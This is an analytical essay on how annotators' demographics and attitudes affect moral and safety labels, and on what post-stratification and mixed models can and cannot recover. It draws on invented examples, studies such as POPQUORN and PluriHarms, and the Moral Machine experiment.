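| Share calling the act wrong | Under 45 | 45 or older | Mixed 80:20, as in the pool | Mixed 50:50, as in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the wedding | 30% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| Reading messages, result A | 50% | 90% | 58% | 70% |
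| Reading messages, result B | 50% | 40% | 48% | 45% |

In result A, older people are 40 points harsher on both acts, which is a pure group effect. Changing the age mix raises both figures by 12 points, so reading the messages stays 20 points higher. In result B, older people are harsher about the wedding but more lenient about the messages, which is an item-by-group effect. The pool ranks reading the messages as worse than skipping the wedding, and the population ranks them the other way round. If every group thinks one act is worse than another, any mixture of the groups will too, so weighting can reverse the order of two acts only when the groups disagree about it.

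A pure group effect can still cause errors, because whether a program answers "it's wrong" depends on the share of annotators who call an act wrong, not just on how the acts rank. A pool with too few older people could rank every act correctly and still put many acts on the wrong side of 50%.

The same distinction applies to within-stratum selection. If annotators are 5 points more lenient than others in their stratum on every act, all the post-stratified means are 5 points too low but in the right order. If they are more lenient about some acts than others, the order may be wrong too, and weighting on the recorded characteristics won't correct it. A mixed model doesn't help either, because its estimates for older people describe older annotators, not older people in general.

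Many published models have no item-by-group term, so they estimate only the average difference between groups across all items. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. Their regression included gender, race, age and education, plus an effect for each comment, and found no significant difference between men and women. But women could have rated half the comments higher than men did and the other half lower, and the average difference would still have been close to zero.

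In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) also used a model without this term to test whether raters from different cultures give different safety ratings. They then sorted the raters' countries into four groups, by how traditional or secular they are and how much they value survival or self-expression, and looked at each item separately. In most of the data sets, roughly one item in ten was probably unsafe according to exactly one group. A single harshness score for each culture would not identify those items.

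Estimating how each group responds to a *feature* of the items takes fewer annotators than estimating a separate effect for every combination of item and group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) modelled how a chatbot conversation's degree of harm affected each ethnic group's ratings, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. Every group gave worse ratings to more harmful conversations, and the effect was especially strong among Indigenous and South Asian raters, although only ten raters were Indigenous. A moral data set could use features such as whether an act breaks a promise or involves a relative.

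### When an interaction is not a moral disagreement

Two groups that rank acts differently must show an item-by-group effect, but groups that agree on the ranking can show one too. Suppose one group rates the severity of three acts as 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while another rates them 1, 3 and 5. The mixed model gives item-by-group effects of half a point for the mildest and the worst act, even though both groups rank the acts in the same order. The second group may have stronger feelings or may just use the ends of the scale more.

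In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) try to separate annotator effects from moral content. They point out that real ratings can violate the common assumptions that each rater adds a constant to the true severity, or shifts and stretches the scale. Instead, they measure whether a group gives higher scores to items that a reference group, either trained raters or the rest of the crowd, more often marks as violations. Because this tests whether a group tracks severity as the reference group defines it, a group with different moral priorities would do badly on the measure, just as a careless one would.

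The same problem arises with individual annotators. A person who gives low ratings throughout may have a low opinion of everything or may just avoid high numbers. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore treats a participant's overall rating level as ambiguous and counts only the interaction between person and target as evidence of personal taste.

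Real differences of opinion can take more than one form. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed about 20,000 people's judgements of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. In judging faces, people mostly gave different weight to the same qualities. With artworks, some preferences were reversed. In the main art data set, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on abstract versus figurative art, so the average doesn't show which of the two they prefer. Reversals were far less common when a different sample judged the same artworks, so the form of disagreement depended partly on who was sampled. These were matters of taste, but moral judgements could follow either pattern. People might differ in how much a family duty counts, or some might object to the duty itself.

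Analysts usually fit the sum for yes-or-no labels on the logit scale, not in percentages, so the same age effect can produce percentage gaps of different sizes. The odds that an older annotator condemns skipping the wedding are 7 to 3, against 3 to 7 for a younger one, so they are about 5.4 times as high. If the same factor applies to an act that 90% of younger annotators condemn, 98% of older annotators condemn it. The age gap is 40 points for the first act and 8 for the second, although the logit model has no item-by-group effect. Te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016) mention this property of logistic models in *A novel method for modelling interaction between categorical variables*. Reversals of order appear on both scales, so they are better evidence of moral disagreement than the size of an interaction.

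### What the data must contain

To tell whether a harsh judgement reflects the annotator or the act, an analyst needs several people per item and several items per person. In Social Chemistry, the best candidate for this analysis is the subset of 400 rules with 50 workers each.

Separating a firm personal view from a slip takes even more data, because the same person has to consider the same item again. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found such data for a logic task, not a moral one. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, and two months later they reviewed their own and one another's answers. Chew and colleagues warn that with few annotators or repeats, the parts of a label can become impossible to separate. An analyst can still fit a model to such data, but the estimates may be little help in telling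 which part the variation belongs to.

Their analysis also shows that whether ambiguous pairs produced more errors depended on how they defined an error. When they defined it as a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. When they defined it as an answer that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower. Annotators disagreed with one another about the ambiguous pairs but tended to stand by their own answers.

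### Why "general" always refers to some population

The item effect is what remains after taking out group and individual effects, so it seems the natural candidate for general moral content. But the model as written doesn't determine it, because an analyst could add 10 points to every group effect, subtract 10 from the overall mean, and get the same predictions. The usual remedy is to require that the group effects average zero, which means choosing how to weight the groups.

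Let *m*ᵢₖ be the mean label that group *k* gives to item *i*, in percentages, and let *w*ₖ be the weight of group *k*, with the weights adding up to 1. The item effect is

*a*ᵢ(*w*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*m*ᵢₖ − the average of Σₖ *w*ₖ*m*ᵢₖ over all items.

If we include only the two acts in result B of the table, skipping the wedding gets 38% and reading the messages gets 48% under the pool's weights. The average is 43%, so the item effects are −5 and +5. Under the population's weights, the figures are 50% and 45%, the average is 47.5%, and the effects are +2.5 and −2.5. The answers are the same, but the change in weights moves skipping the wedding from better than the average act to worse.

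A short formula gives the size of the change. If *d*ᵢₖ is the item-by-group effect under the old weights *w*, then switching to new weights *v* gives

*a*ᵢ(*v*) = *a*ᵢ(*w*) + Σₖ *v*ₖ*d*ᵢₖ.

This follows from writing each *m*ᵢₖ as the sum of its parts and averaging over the groups using *v*. The overall mean and the group effects contribute the same amount to every item, so they cancel when the average item is subtracted. Only the old item effect and the newly weighted interactions remain. For the wedding, the interactions under the pool's weights are −5 for younger people and +20 for older people, so the new effect is −5 + 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 20 = +2.5.

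If all the interactions are zero, the item effects are the same for every possible population, and the pool's make-up affects only the overall level of condemnation. Otherwise, the definition of an item effect depends on the weights.

te Grotenhuis and colleagues show how large the difference can be in a regression of body mass index on age group and having children, with data on 3,314 Dutch adults. Childless people have an index 1.92 points lower if the comparison uses only the youngest group, 1.12 points lower if each age group counts equally, and 0.90 points lower if the calculation takes account of the groups' sizes in the sample. All three versions of the model make identical predictions for every respondent. Giving groups equal weight may sound neutral, but it describes a population in which all the groups are the same size.

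Training a moral model involves the same choice, whether or not the developers notice it. A model that receives only the description of an act has no information about who is judging. If developers train it to predict the average of the raw labels, it can at best reproduce the mix of groups in its annotator pool. Training on weighted labels would replace that mix with the proportions of a target population, so the model's verdicts would still depend on which population was chosen.

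### Three meanings of general moral content

"General moral content" can mean the population's average judgement, the judgements all groups share, or what is morally correct. Researchers can make progress on the first two, using different tools for each.

Post-stratification, raking and MRP all estimate the population average, although within-stratum selection can still bias the result.

Identifying the verdicts that all groups share requires a separate estimate for each group, because an average across groups can hide their differences. The mixed model and the regression stage of MRP both provide these estimates. An analyst might count a verdict as shared if a majority of every group gives it. Small item-by-group effects don't establish that a verdict is shared, because an act that divides every group in half has no such effects and no shared verdict. Partial pooling can also make groups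 with little data look more like the others than they are. Any finding about "all groups" covers only the groups in the data. Two age groups may agree perfectly while religious and non-religious people within them disagree.

These methods use records of who gave which verdict to estimate how many people would give it. They don't establish what is morally correct. A relativist who thinks right and wrong are whatever a society accepts could treat the population average as the correct moral verdict, but that view needs a philosophical defence, which the labels don't provide.

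Patterns of disagreement also don't establish whether labels reflect annotator effects or general moral content. Chew and colleagues point out that annotators may agree because they use the same mental shortcut or learned from the same guidelines, and may disagree because some are experts and others novices. They therefore treat stable disagreement as evidence that people interpret items differently, not as proof that several answers are true.

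### Three test cases

The invented results below show how the meanings differ. They are given as percentages so that the smaller differences are visible. Each row uses the same pool of 80 younger and 20 older annotators and assumes no selection within strata.

| Share calling the act wrong | Under 45 | 45 or older | Raw label mean | Post-stratified mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting an animal for fun | 98% | 99% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
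| Skipping the wedding | 30% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| Marrying someone of another race, in a prejudiced society | 88% | 92% | 88.8% | 90% |

Weighting hardly matters for judgements about hurting an animal, because both groups condemn it. Most readers will also say that it really is wrong, but if asked why, they would cite the animal's pain rather than the 98.5% figure.

The two age groups disagree about the wedding. The population average of 50% is correct, but it is 20 points away from the typical view in either group. Averages can hide such disagreement in real moral data too. In *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, some pictures got nearly the same moral rating from everyone, while ratings of others had a standard deviation of about 1.5 scale points. This variation in agreement occurred across the moral spectrum.

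Saakyan and colleagues give an extreme example from a data set on offensive language, an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression found it harmful, but all five from traditional countries that value self-expression did. The raw share of raters who found it harmful is 38%, and giving the two groups equal weight makes it 50%. Neither figure is close to either group's view. Although there were only thirteen raters, the researchers' method, which starts from a uniform prior, gives a probability of about 98% that the majorities of these two groups fall on opposite sides. This calculation assumes that the raters resemble random draws from their groups, so it could be wrong if selection within the groups made them unrepresentative.

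When groups disagree this much, the choice of target population can change the majority judgement. Homan and colleagues describe a short exchange in which a person proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of 104 American raters, 61 (59%) called it unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White ones. About a quarter of the raters were White. If the target population were 60% White and the other groups kept their relative proportions, the weighted share calling the exchange unsafe would drop to about 48%. Weighting would make the estimate more representative, but "unsafe" would lose its majority. Whether a majority should decide such a case is a separate question, discussed later with the use of the population average as a standard.

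Judgements of interracial marriage are the hardest case for anyone who hopes to extract moral truth from labels. Statistically, they look much like judgements of hurting an animal. Large majorities of both age groups condemn interracial marriage, the composition effect is only −1.2 points, and there is little sign of disagreement between groups. A larger pool or a perfect probability sample would only measure this prejudice more precisely.

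Recruiting more widely might help if the pool had left out people who reject the prejudice, because groups would then appear to disagree on the item. But if those people were a small minority, the average would hardly move. If every group in the society shared the prejudice, there would be no disagreement to find. An analyst who calls the 90% a prejudice is relying on reasons about equality and harm, and would have the same reasons if the figure were 10%.

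## How much annotators' demographics change their labels

Weighting changes a label mean only when the strata disagree. With two groups, the size of the change is

(a group's share of the population − its share of the pool) × (its label mean − the other group's label mean).

In the wedding example, older people's share of the pool is 30 points too low and they are 40 points harsher, so weighting adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. Researchers can use a census to find the gap in share, but to measure the gap in harshness they need experiments that record who gave each label. Most of these experiments are about offensive language or chatbot safety. Fewer are about moral judgements, and the other results may not apply to them, because a person can find a comment offensive without thinking it wrong to post it.

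### Offensive comments

The regression in which Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men and women used data from POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The samples matched the US population on sex, age and race. For the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 ratings. Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many borderline comments, where they expected people's backgrounds to matter most.

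| Annotators | Compared with | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Non-binary people | Men | −0.24 |
| Black | Asian | +0.18 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 |
| Aged 25–29 | Youngest group | −0.19 |
| Aged 35–39 | Youngest group | −0.14 |
| Aged 60–64 | Youngest group | +0.31 |
| Over 65 | Youngest group | +0.12 |

Education made no significant difference. On average, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher than White annotators did. If a pool had 10 percentage points too many White annotators and 10 too few Black annotators, weighting would raise the average rating by 0.03 points.

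The differences are also less certain than their p-values suggest. The regression has an effect for each comment but none for each annotator, so it treats 50 ratings from one person much like ratings from 50 people. Suppose that annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of half a point and that the sample has 30 Black annotators. The standard error of their mean would then be at least 0.5 ÷ √30 = 0.09. The standard error of the difference between Black and Asian annotators would be larger still, but the regression gives 0.045. The null result for gender is also less precise than the regression implies. With about 130 men and 130 women, the same assumption gives a standard error of 0.06 instead of 0.02, so the real difference could be a tenth of a point in either direction.

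Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the comments' original scores from an earlier data set. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, against roughly 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens take this as a sign that the original annotators were mostly White. But a sample that mirrors the US population yields only about one Black rating per comment and five or six White ones. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so the White averages would correlate better with almost any set of scores, whoever the original annotators were.

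Some group differences have causes other than values. In POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, where most questions had a correct answer, people with graduate degrees scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with only a high-school education. Some of the variation in moral labels could likewise come from how people read the item.

### Chatbot safety

POPQUORN's regression adds together separate effects of race, age and gender, so it would miss a difference that exists only among, say, South Asian women. Homan and colleagues looked for such differences in the safety ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 chatbot conversations. Their multilevel models include an effect for each rater as well as each conversation, which avoids the problem with POPQUORN's standard errors. The models are also Bayesian, so they give a probability for each possible size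 of an effect.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. There was an 89% probability that men and women differed at all, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. The two characteristics mattered more in combination. East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were roughly half those of White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to call one unsafe. Raking to race and gender separately could therefore produce errors, because it does not guarantee that East Asian women get their correct share of the weight.

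Small groups limit what such models can establish. The estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 3.12 times as high for Indigenous raters without a college education as for White raters. But the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference, and there were only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels. Homan and colleagues also report a strong age effect, but its direction is unclear because they describe older raters as more likely to see danger in one passage of the paper and less likely in another.

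We can't tell from their models how much of the variation is demographic. The predictors together explain 28% to 30% of the variance, but one of them is the phase of data collection, and the last phase used different and more harmful conversations. Adding the intersections to the separate effects raised the explained variance from 28.1% to 29.7%.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot requests for harmfulness, from 0 to 100, which separated the effects of annotators and content more cleanly. Features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included interactions among traits. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.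 Race, income and religion had no significant effect of their own.

The 6.9% may be partly due to chance, because it comes from a model with 24 predictors and only 100 people. An ordinary regression of that size would account for about a quarter of the differences between people's average ratings even if none of the traits mattered.

### The share of variance in moral labels

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used the same method on ten data sets, including two on moral acceptability. They predicted each label from the annotator's recorded traits, with a separate baseline for each text. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the labels, depending on the data set.

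| Data set | What people judged | Explained by traits | Explained by the text | Traits' share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Acceptability of an act | 9.7% | 33.5% | 14.6% |
| NLPositionality | Acceptability of an act | 0.5% | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | Whether a post could offend | 3.1% | 72.7% | 11.4% |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 4.1% |
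| POPQUORN | Politeness | 1.4% | 44.0% | 2.5% |

The last column matters most for weighting. It shows the annotators' traits' share of the variance that remains after the text's share is removed. The text's share is left out because some texts are worse than others, and no trait of the annotators could explain that difference.

The estimates from the two moral data sets are very different, 9.7% for Social Chemistry and 0.5% for NLPositionality, and both have weaknesses. Social Chemistry's workers mostly transcribed a verdict already contained in a rule, so the 9.7% reflects differences in how they read the rules more than differences in their own opinions. The pool is also small enough for irrelevant traits to appear to matter by chance. If individual habits accounted for 30% of the variance, 15 demographic categories with no real effect would still explain about 0.3 × 15 ÷ 136 = 3.3% of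 the variance among 137 workers. Such chance effects are less likely in NLPositionality, which has about 50 ratings for each of 291 situations, from volunteers in 87 countries. But the volunteers gave little information about themselves, so the 0.5% could be too low.

For comparison, Hu and Collier found that traits explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. The survey they used recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and a vote is one question with two well-known sides.

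These percentages are easy to misread, because a large gap between groups can explain a small share of the variance. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and one group's share of yes answers is as far above 50% as the other's is below. The share of variance explained by group is then the square of the gap, so the 40-point age gap over the wedding explains only 0.4² = 16% of the variance.

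| Share of disagreement explained | Gap between the groups | Change from weighting an 80:20 pool to 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 4% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 16% | 40 points | 12 points |

This is only a rough guide to the real data sets, where the figures combine several traits and average over many texts. Still, even 4% could change the majority on a closely divided item. Hu and Collier's regression also misses any trait that makes people harsher about some acts and more lenient about others, because it gives each trait a single effect for all texts.

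### Moral profiles

*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), a study of online "cancelling", gives an example of effects that cancel out in this way. Lo and colleagues asked 57 students, activists and researchers to rate YouTube comments about six disgraced or controversial celebrities from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). The annotators also completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Lo and colleagues divided them into 41 people who cared relatively little about the group-centred values of loyalty, authority and purity, and 16 who cared more about them.

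| Comments about | Less group-centred | More group-centred | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 2.07 |

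Annotators with the two moral profiles gave the same average rating overall, but their ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. The more group-centred annotators judged comments about DeGeneres and Bailey more harshly and comments about the rest more leniently. Gender looks more like a general group effect, with women judging more harshly for five of the six celebrities.

Lo and colleagues conclude that moral profile drives disagreement about particular celebrities more than gender does. The averages don't clearly support this, since the largest gap in the table is between men and women, over Halle Bailey. Annotators also rated different comments, and one group had only 16 people, so some of the gaps could come from which comments each group received.

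The annotators' moral foundations did not correlate significantly with their gender, age or role. If this held in general, weighting a sample to correct its share of women or older people would not correct its mix of moral profiles. But with 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could have missed weaker ones. All but three of the annotators also belonged to the two youngest generations, so the sample provides very little evidence about whether older people have different moral profiles.

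*Who and What?*, the analysis of hateful-language labels, provides some support for the importance of moral attitudes. The care foundation was the only annotator characteristic with a robust effect by itself in both of the paper's models. About 40% of the robust effects were interactions between a feature of the text and a characteristic of the annotator. But some of these appeared in only one half of the annotators, so a pattern found in one pool may not hold in another.

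Some studies ignore annotators' traits and model each annotator individually. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, did this with about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled with the moral foundations each tweet expressed. These labels describe a tweet's moral content, not whether anyone acted wrongly. A standard language model given only the text scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual labels. Adding a constant leaning towards certain labels for each annotator raised the score to 66.8, and also allowing each annotator to respond differently to the text raised it to 72.8.

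So most of the gain came from people reacting differently to particular content, rather than from some people being more inclined to see morality in general. Ren and colleagues didn't use demographics, so the result doesn't show how much of this census categories could have captured. Some of it may not reflect moral perspective, since separate clusters of annotators worked on largely separate sets of tweets.

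### Stable averages

One recent data set seems at first to show that demographics hardly matter. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice of language models with people's preferences, using about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten raters chose between two options in each of 2,262 scenarios, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to the team or hide it. One option shows a particular trait (empathy, assertiveness, emotion regulation or impulsiveness) and the other doesn't.

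Average support for the option that shows the trait barely varied between groups. For empathy, it was 42% among both English and American raters, 41% among women and 43% among men. The biggest gap among the larger groups was for empathy, where raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% for older groups. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a sign of some stability across demographics. The dilemmas are about practical advice, so the finding doesn't directly apply to moral verdicts.

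But each of these figures is an average over hundreds of scenarios, so opposite differences can cancel. If older people were 20 points more likely than younger people to choose the empathetic option in half the scenarios and 20 points less likely in the other half, the two groups' average support would be identical. The averages are even less informative because the researchers had a language model steer some scenarios towards the option that shows the trait and others away from it, so overall support depends largely on the mix.

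Ten raters per scenario are too few to compare groups on any single scenario, but comparing pairs of raters could reveal whether the groups differ. Let *p* be the share of one group that picks an option and *r* the share of the other. Two people from the same group will agree more often than two people from different groups, and the difference (averaging over the two groups) is exactly

(*p* − *r*)².

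Because the gap is squared, differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. In the example above, pairs from the same group would agree 4 percentage points more often in every scenario. With 45 pairs of raters per scenario, there would be about 100,000 pairs to compare, although the pairs overlap and so contain less information than 100,000 independent pairs would.

*GRASP* (2023) combines agreement within a group and agreement across groups into one index, then uses permutation tests to estimate how large the index could be by chance. In two data sets of subjective labels, this method revealed systematic disagreement across several intersectional subgroups.

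### Groups or individuals?

Researchers draw different lessons from this evidence. Pei and Jurgens think demographically balanced annotator pools are important for reducing bias. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting widely and recording who the raters are. If money is short, they would have each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one.

By contrast, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Demographics* that labels depend much more on the individual than on the group. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict about 147,000 labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

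When the model had already seen other labels from the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions, but the annotators' identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the numbers alone. Demographics helped mainly with annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, which suggests that the model was using the combination to identify individuals. For new annotators, demographics improved predictions very little over the text alone.

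Deng, Zhang and colleagues also got better predictions on six of eight data sets by representing annotators individually (*You Are What You Annotate*, 2023). But Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which annotators' demographics improved predictions and their identification numbers made predictions worse. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) notes that some researchers attribute a significant part of disagreement to demographics, and others only a limited part.

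None of the five tasks in *Beyond Demographics* is a moral one. More fundamentally, its results don't settle whether weighting matters, because a demographic trait can be a poor guide to individual answers and still have a large effect on the average. In the wedding example, guessing "not wrong" for every annotator is right 62% of the time, and knowing each annotator's age raises this to only 70%. Yet weighting by age turns the 62% majority into a tie.

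Even so, a model that had learned a 40-point gap should have predicted new annotators' labels better than one that saw only the text. The lack of improvement suggests that the average gaps in these five tasks are considerably smaller, or that the model had too few annotators to learn from. It trained on 1,036 annotators for sentiment but only 86 for safety, and those 86 had to cover every combination of four characteristics.

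Philosophers have a related dispute about whether people's intuitions vary by culture, age and gender. Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, argues that they vary far less than philosophers expected. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call this account "seriously mistaken" and review studies that found significant differences between groups. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, replies that even those studies show surprising robustness.

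Knobe claims that the pattern of people's intuitions is similar in different groups, not that individual differences are larger than group differences. Groups with similar patterns can still differ significantly in level. For example, one group might condemn killing a bear more strongly than another, while both find it less bad if the bear was attacking a child. In the mixed model, that is a group effect with little item-by-group effect, so weighting would seldom change the order of the acts. The moral profiles in the cancelling study don't fit this description, since they reversed direction between celebrities.

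### When demographic weights make little difference

When demographic gaps are as small as POPQUORN's, post-stratification barely changes the mean rating. The annotator pool would have to be very unbalanced by race for weighting to move the average by even a tenth of a point, and a change that small is hardly worth the precision lost by weighting.

Even large individual differences only add noise if they don't affect who becomes an annotator. When 40% of people would condemn an act and five people label it, the standard error is 22 percentage points, much more than the 6-point change that weighting made in the middle row of the earlier table. Recruiting more people would help that item more than weighting. But noise goes in different directions on different items, so a model trained on thousands of them can largely average it out. Having too few older annotators would still bias the model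 if older people are harsher about most of the items, because those errors would mostly go in the same direction.

If the people who sign up to annotate have unusual attitudes, the error is within-stratum selection, and demographic weights can fail to correct any of it. Suppose that in every age group, 60% of the public but only 30% of annotators have a traditional view of family duty, and that three quarters of traditional people and one quarter of everyone else condemn skipping the wedding. The raw label mean is then 40% and the population mean is 55%, and weighting by age doesn't reduce the difference.

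Younger and older annotators give the same answers, so weighting by age would leave the estimate at 40%, which is 15 points too low. An analyst who saw that the raw and weighted means were the same might wrongly conclude that the make-up of the pool doesn't matter. Only weights based on the attitude itself could correct the error, and pollsters sometimes weight on political variables for the same reason.

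## Post-stratification of the Moral Machine data

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million judgements in *The Moral Machine experiment* about what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. When they post-stratified the answers of their American respondents, most of the results barely changed. As in the invented case of family duty, the small change could mean that the make-up of the sample doesn't matter, or that the weights didn't account for what was unusual about the people in it.

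### The website and its visitors

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

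A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six preferences twice each: for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, women over men, the fit over the large, and people of higher social status over those of lower status. The site also randomly varies who is in the car, who is crossing legally, and which group dies if the car stays on course. This tests three more preferences, for sparing pedestrians over passengers, for sparing lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, and for staying on course over swerving.

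Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate each one's effect separately. Awad and colleagues measure a preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing the younger group is 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older group. One group always survives, so visitors spared the younger one about 74.5% of the time and the older one about 25.5%. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. The weakest was for staying on course, with a difference of 0.06, or about 53% against 47%.

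About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories used the Moral Machine, making an average of 17 decisions each. From October 2016 the site also offered an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, which 492,921 visitors completed. About 70% of participants were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The site later added a mode with classic trolley problems, which drew similar participants. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports that three quarters of those who took the survey were under 32, and the researchers acknowledge "clear signs of self-selection".

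With this many decisions, chance error is tiny (the standard error of the age effect is 0.0008), so the main concern is who visited.

### The American analysis, step by step

Awad and colleagues describe the post-stratification in their supplement. It covers only US respondents who took the survey. They excluded anyone who gave an age outside 15 to 75 or chose "vocational training" or "other" for education, then sorted the rest into 300 cells by age (six bands), gender (two), income (five levels) and education (five levels).

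The population figures came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012–2016. Its public file has about 15 million individual records, so the researchers could count people in every combination of the four characteristics and didn't need raking. The census records filled all 300 cells, but the Moral Machine respondents filled only 280. The researchers dropped the other 20 cells, which held less than 4% of the people in the census file.

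They then reran the regressions, weighting each answer by its cell's share of the census file divided by the cell's share of the respondents.

Dropping the empty cells can't have changed the results much. In the worldwide age result, for example, even if the missing cells held 4% of the population and everyone in them would have spared the older group, the share sparing the younger group would fall only from 74.5% to 71.5%.

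Weighting made little difference to any preference except the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The supplement's text doesn't give the size or direction of that change. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order, and their estimates changed only slightly.

### Why the weights changed so little

The survey answers make this result unsurprising. Awad and colleagues ran a regression for each preference on all six characteristics in the survey, using respondents from every country, and found no effect as large as 0.1. The largest were for gender and religiosity:

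| Respondents | Compared with | Difference in how often they chose the option |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Sparing humans over pets: +0.09 |
| Men | Women | Sparing women over men: −0.06 |
| More religious by one standard deviation | Average | Sparing humans over pets: +0.09 |
| More religious by one standard deviation | Average | Sparing the lawful: −0.08 |
| More religious by one standard deviation | Average | Sparing pedestrians: +0.06 |
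| More religious by one standard deviation | Average | Sparing the fit: −0.06 |

The gender differences are 6 and 9 percentage points, because the regressions code each choice as 0 or 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) likewise treats the 0.49 for age as 49 percentage points. The accepted manuscript mistakenly gives the gender differences as "0.06 percentage point" and "0.09 percentage point", which would make them negligible.

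If these gaps also hold among American visitors, reducing men from 70% of the sample to 50% would lower the share of choices that spare humans over pets by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points and raise the share that spare women over men by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. Awad and colleagues' measure would change by twice as much, because every choice added to one side is subtracted from the other, but the shifts would still be small.

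No demographic split reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for instance, though women did so more strongly. Weighting these groups differently therefore couldn't have reversed the overall result. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey data to compare opposite groups across all nine preferences at once. The largest differences were between age groups and between men and women, but again no preference was reversed.

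The age comparison could hide a different pattern among pensioners. Awad and colleagues compared the oldest quarter of respondents with the youngest quarter, and in Kim and colleagues' version the "older" group starts at 32 and consists largely of people in their thirties and forties. Each comparison also used only one characteristic, so it would miss a reversal that occurs only in some combination, such as among older religious women.

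### Shared preferences or unusual visitors?

The change may be small because most people share these preferences, whatever their age, sex, income or education. It could also be small because selection within each stratum runs in the same direction. For example, a site about driverless cars could attract people who enjoy puzzles and are comfortable with ranking lives, among older women as much as among younger men.

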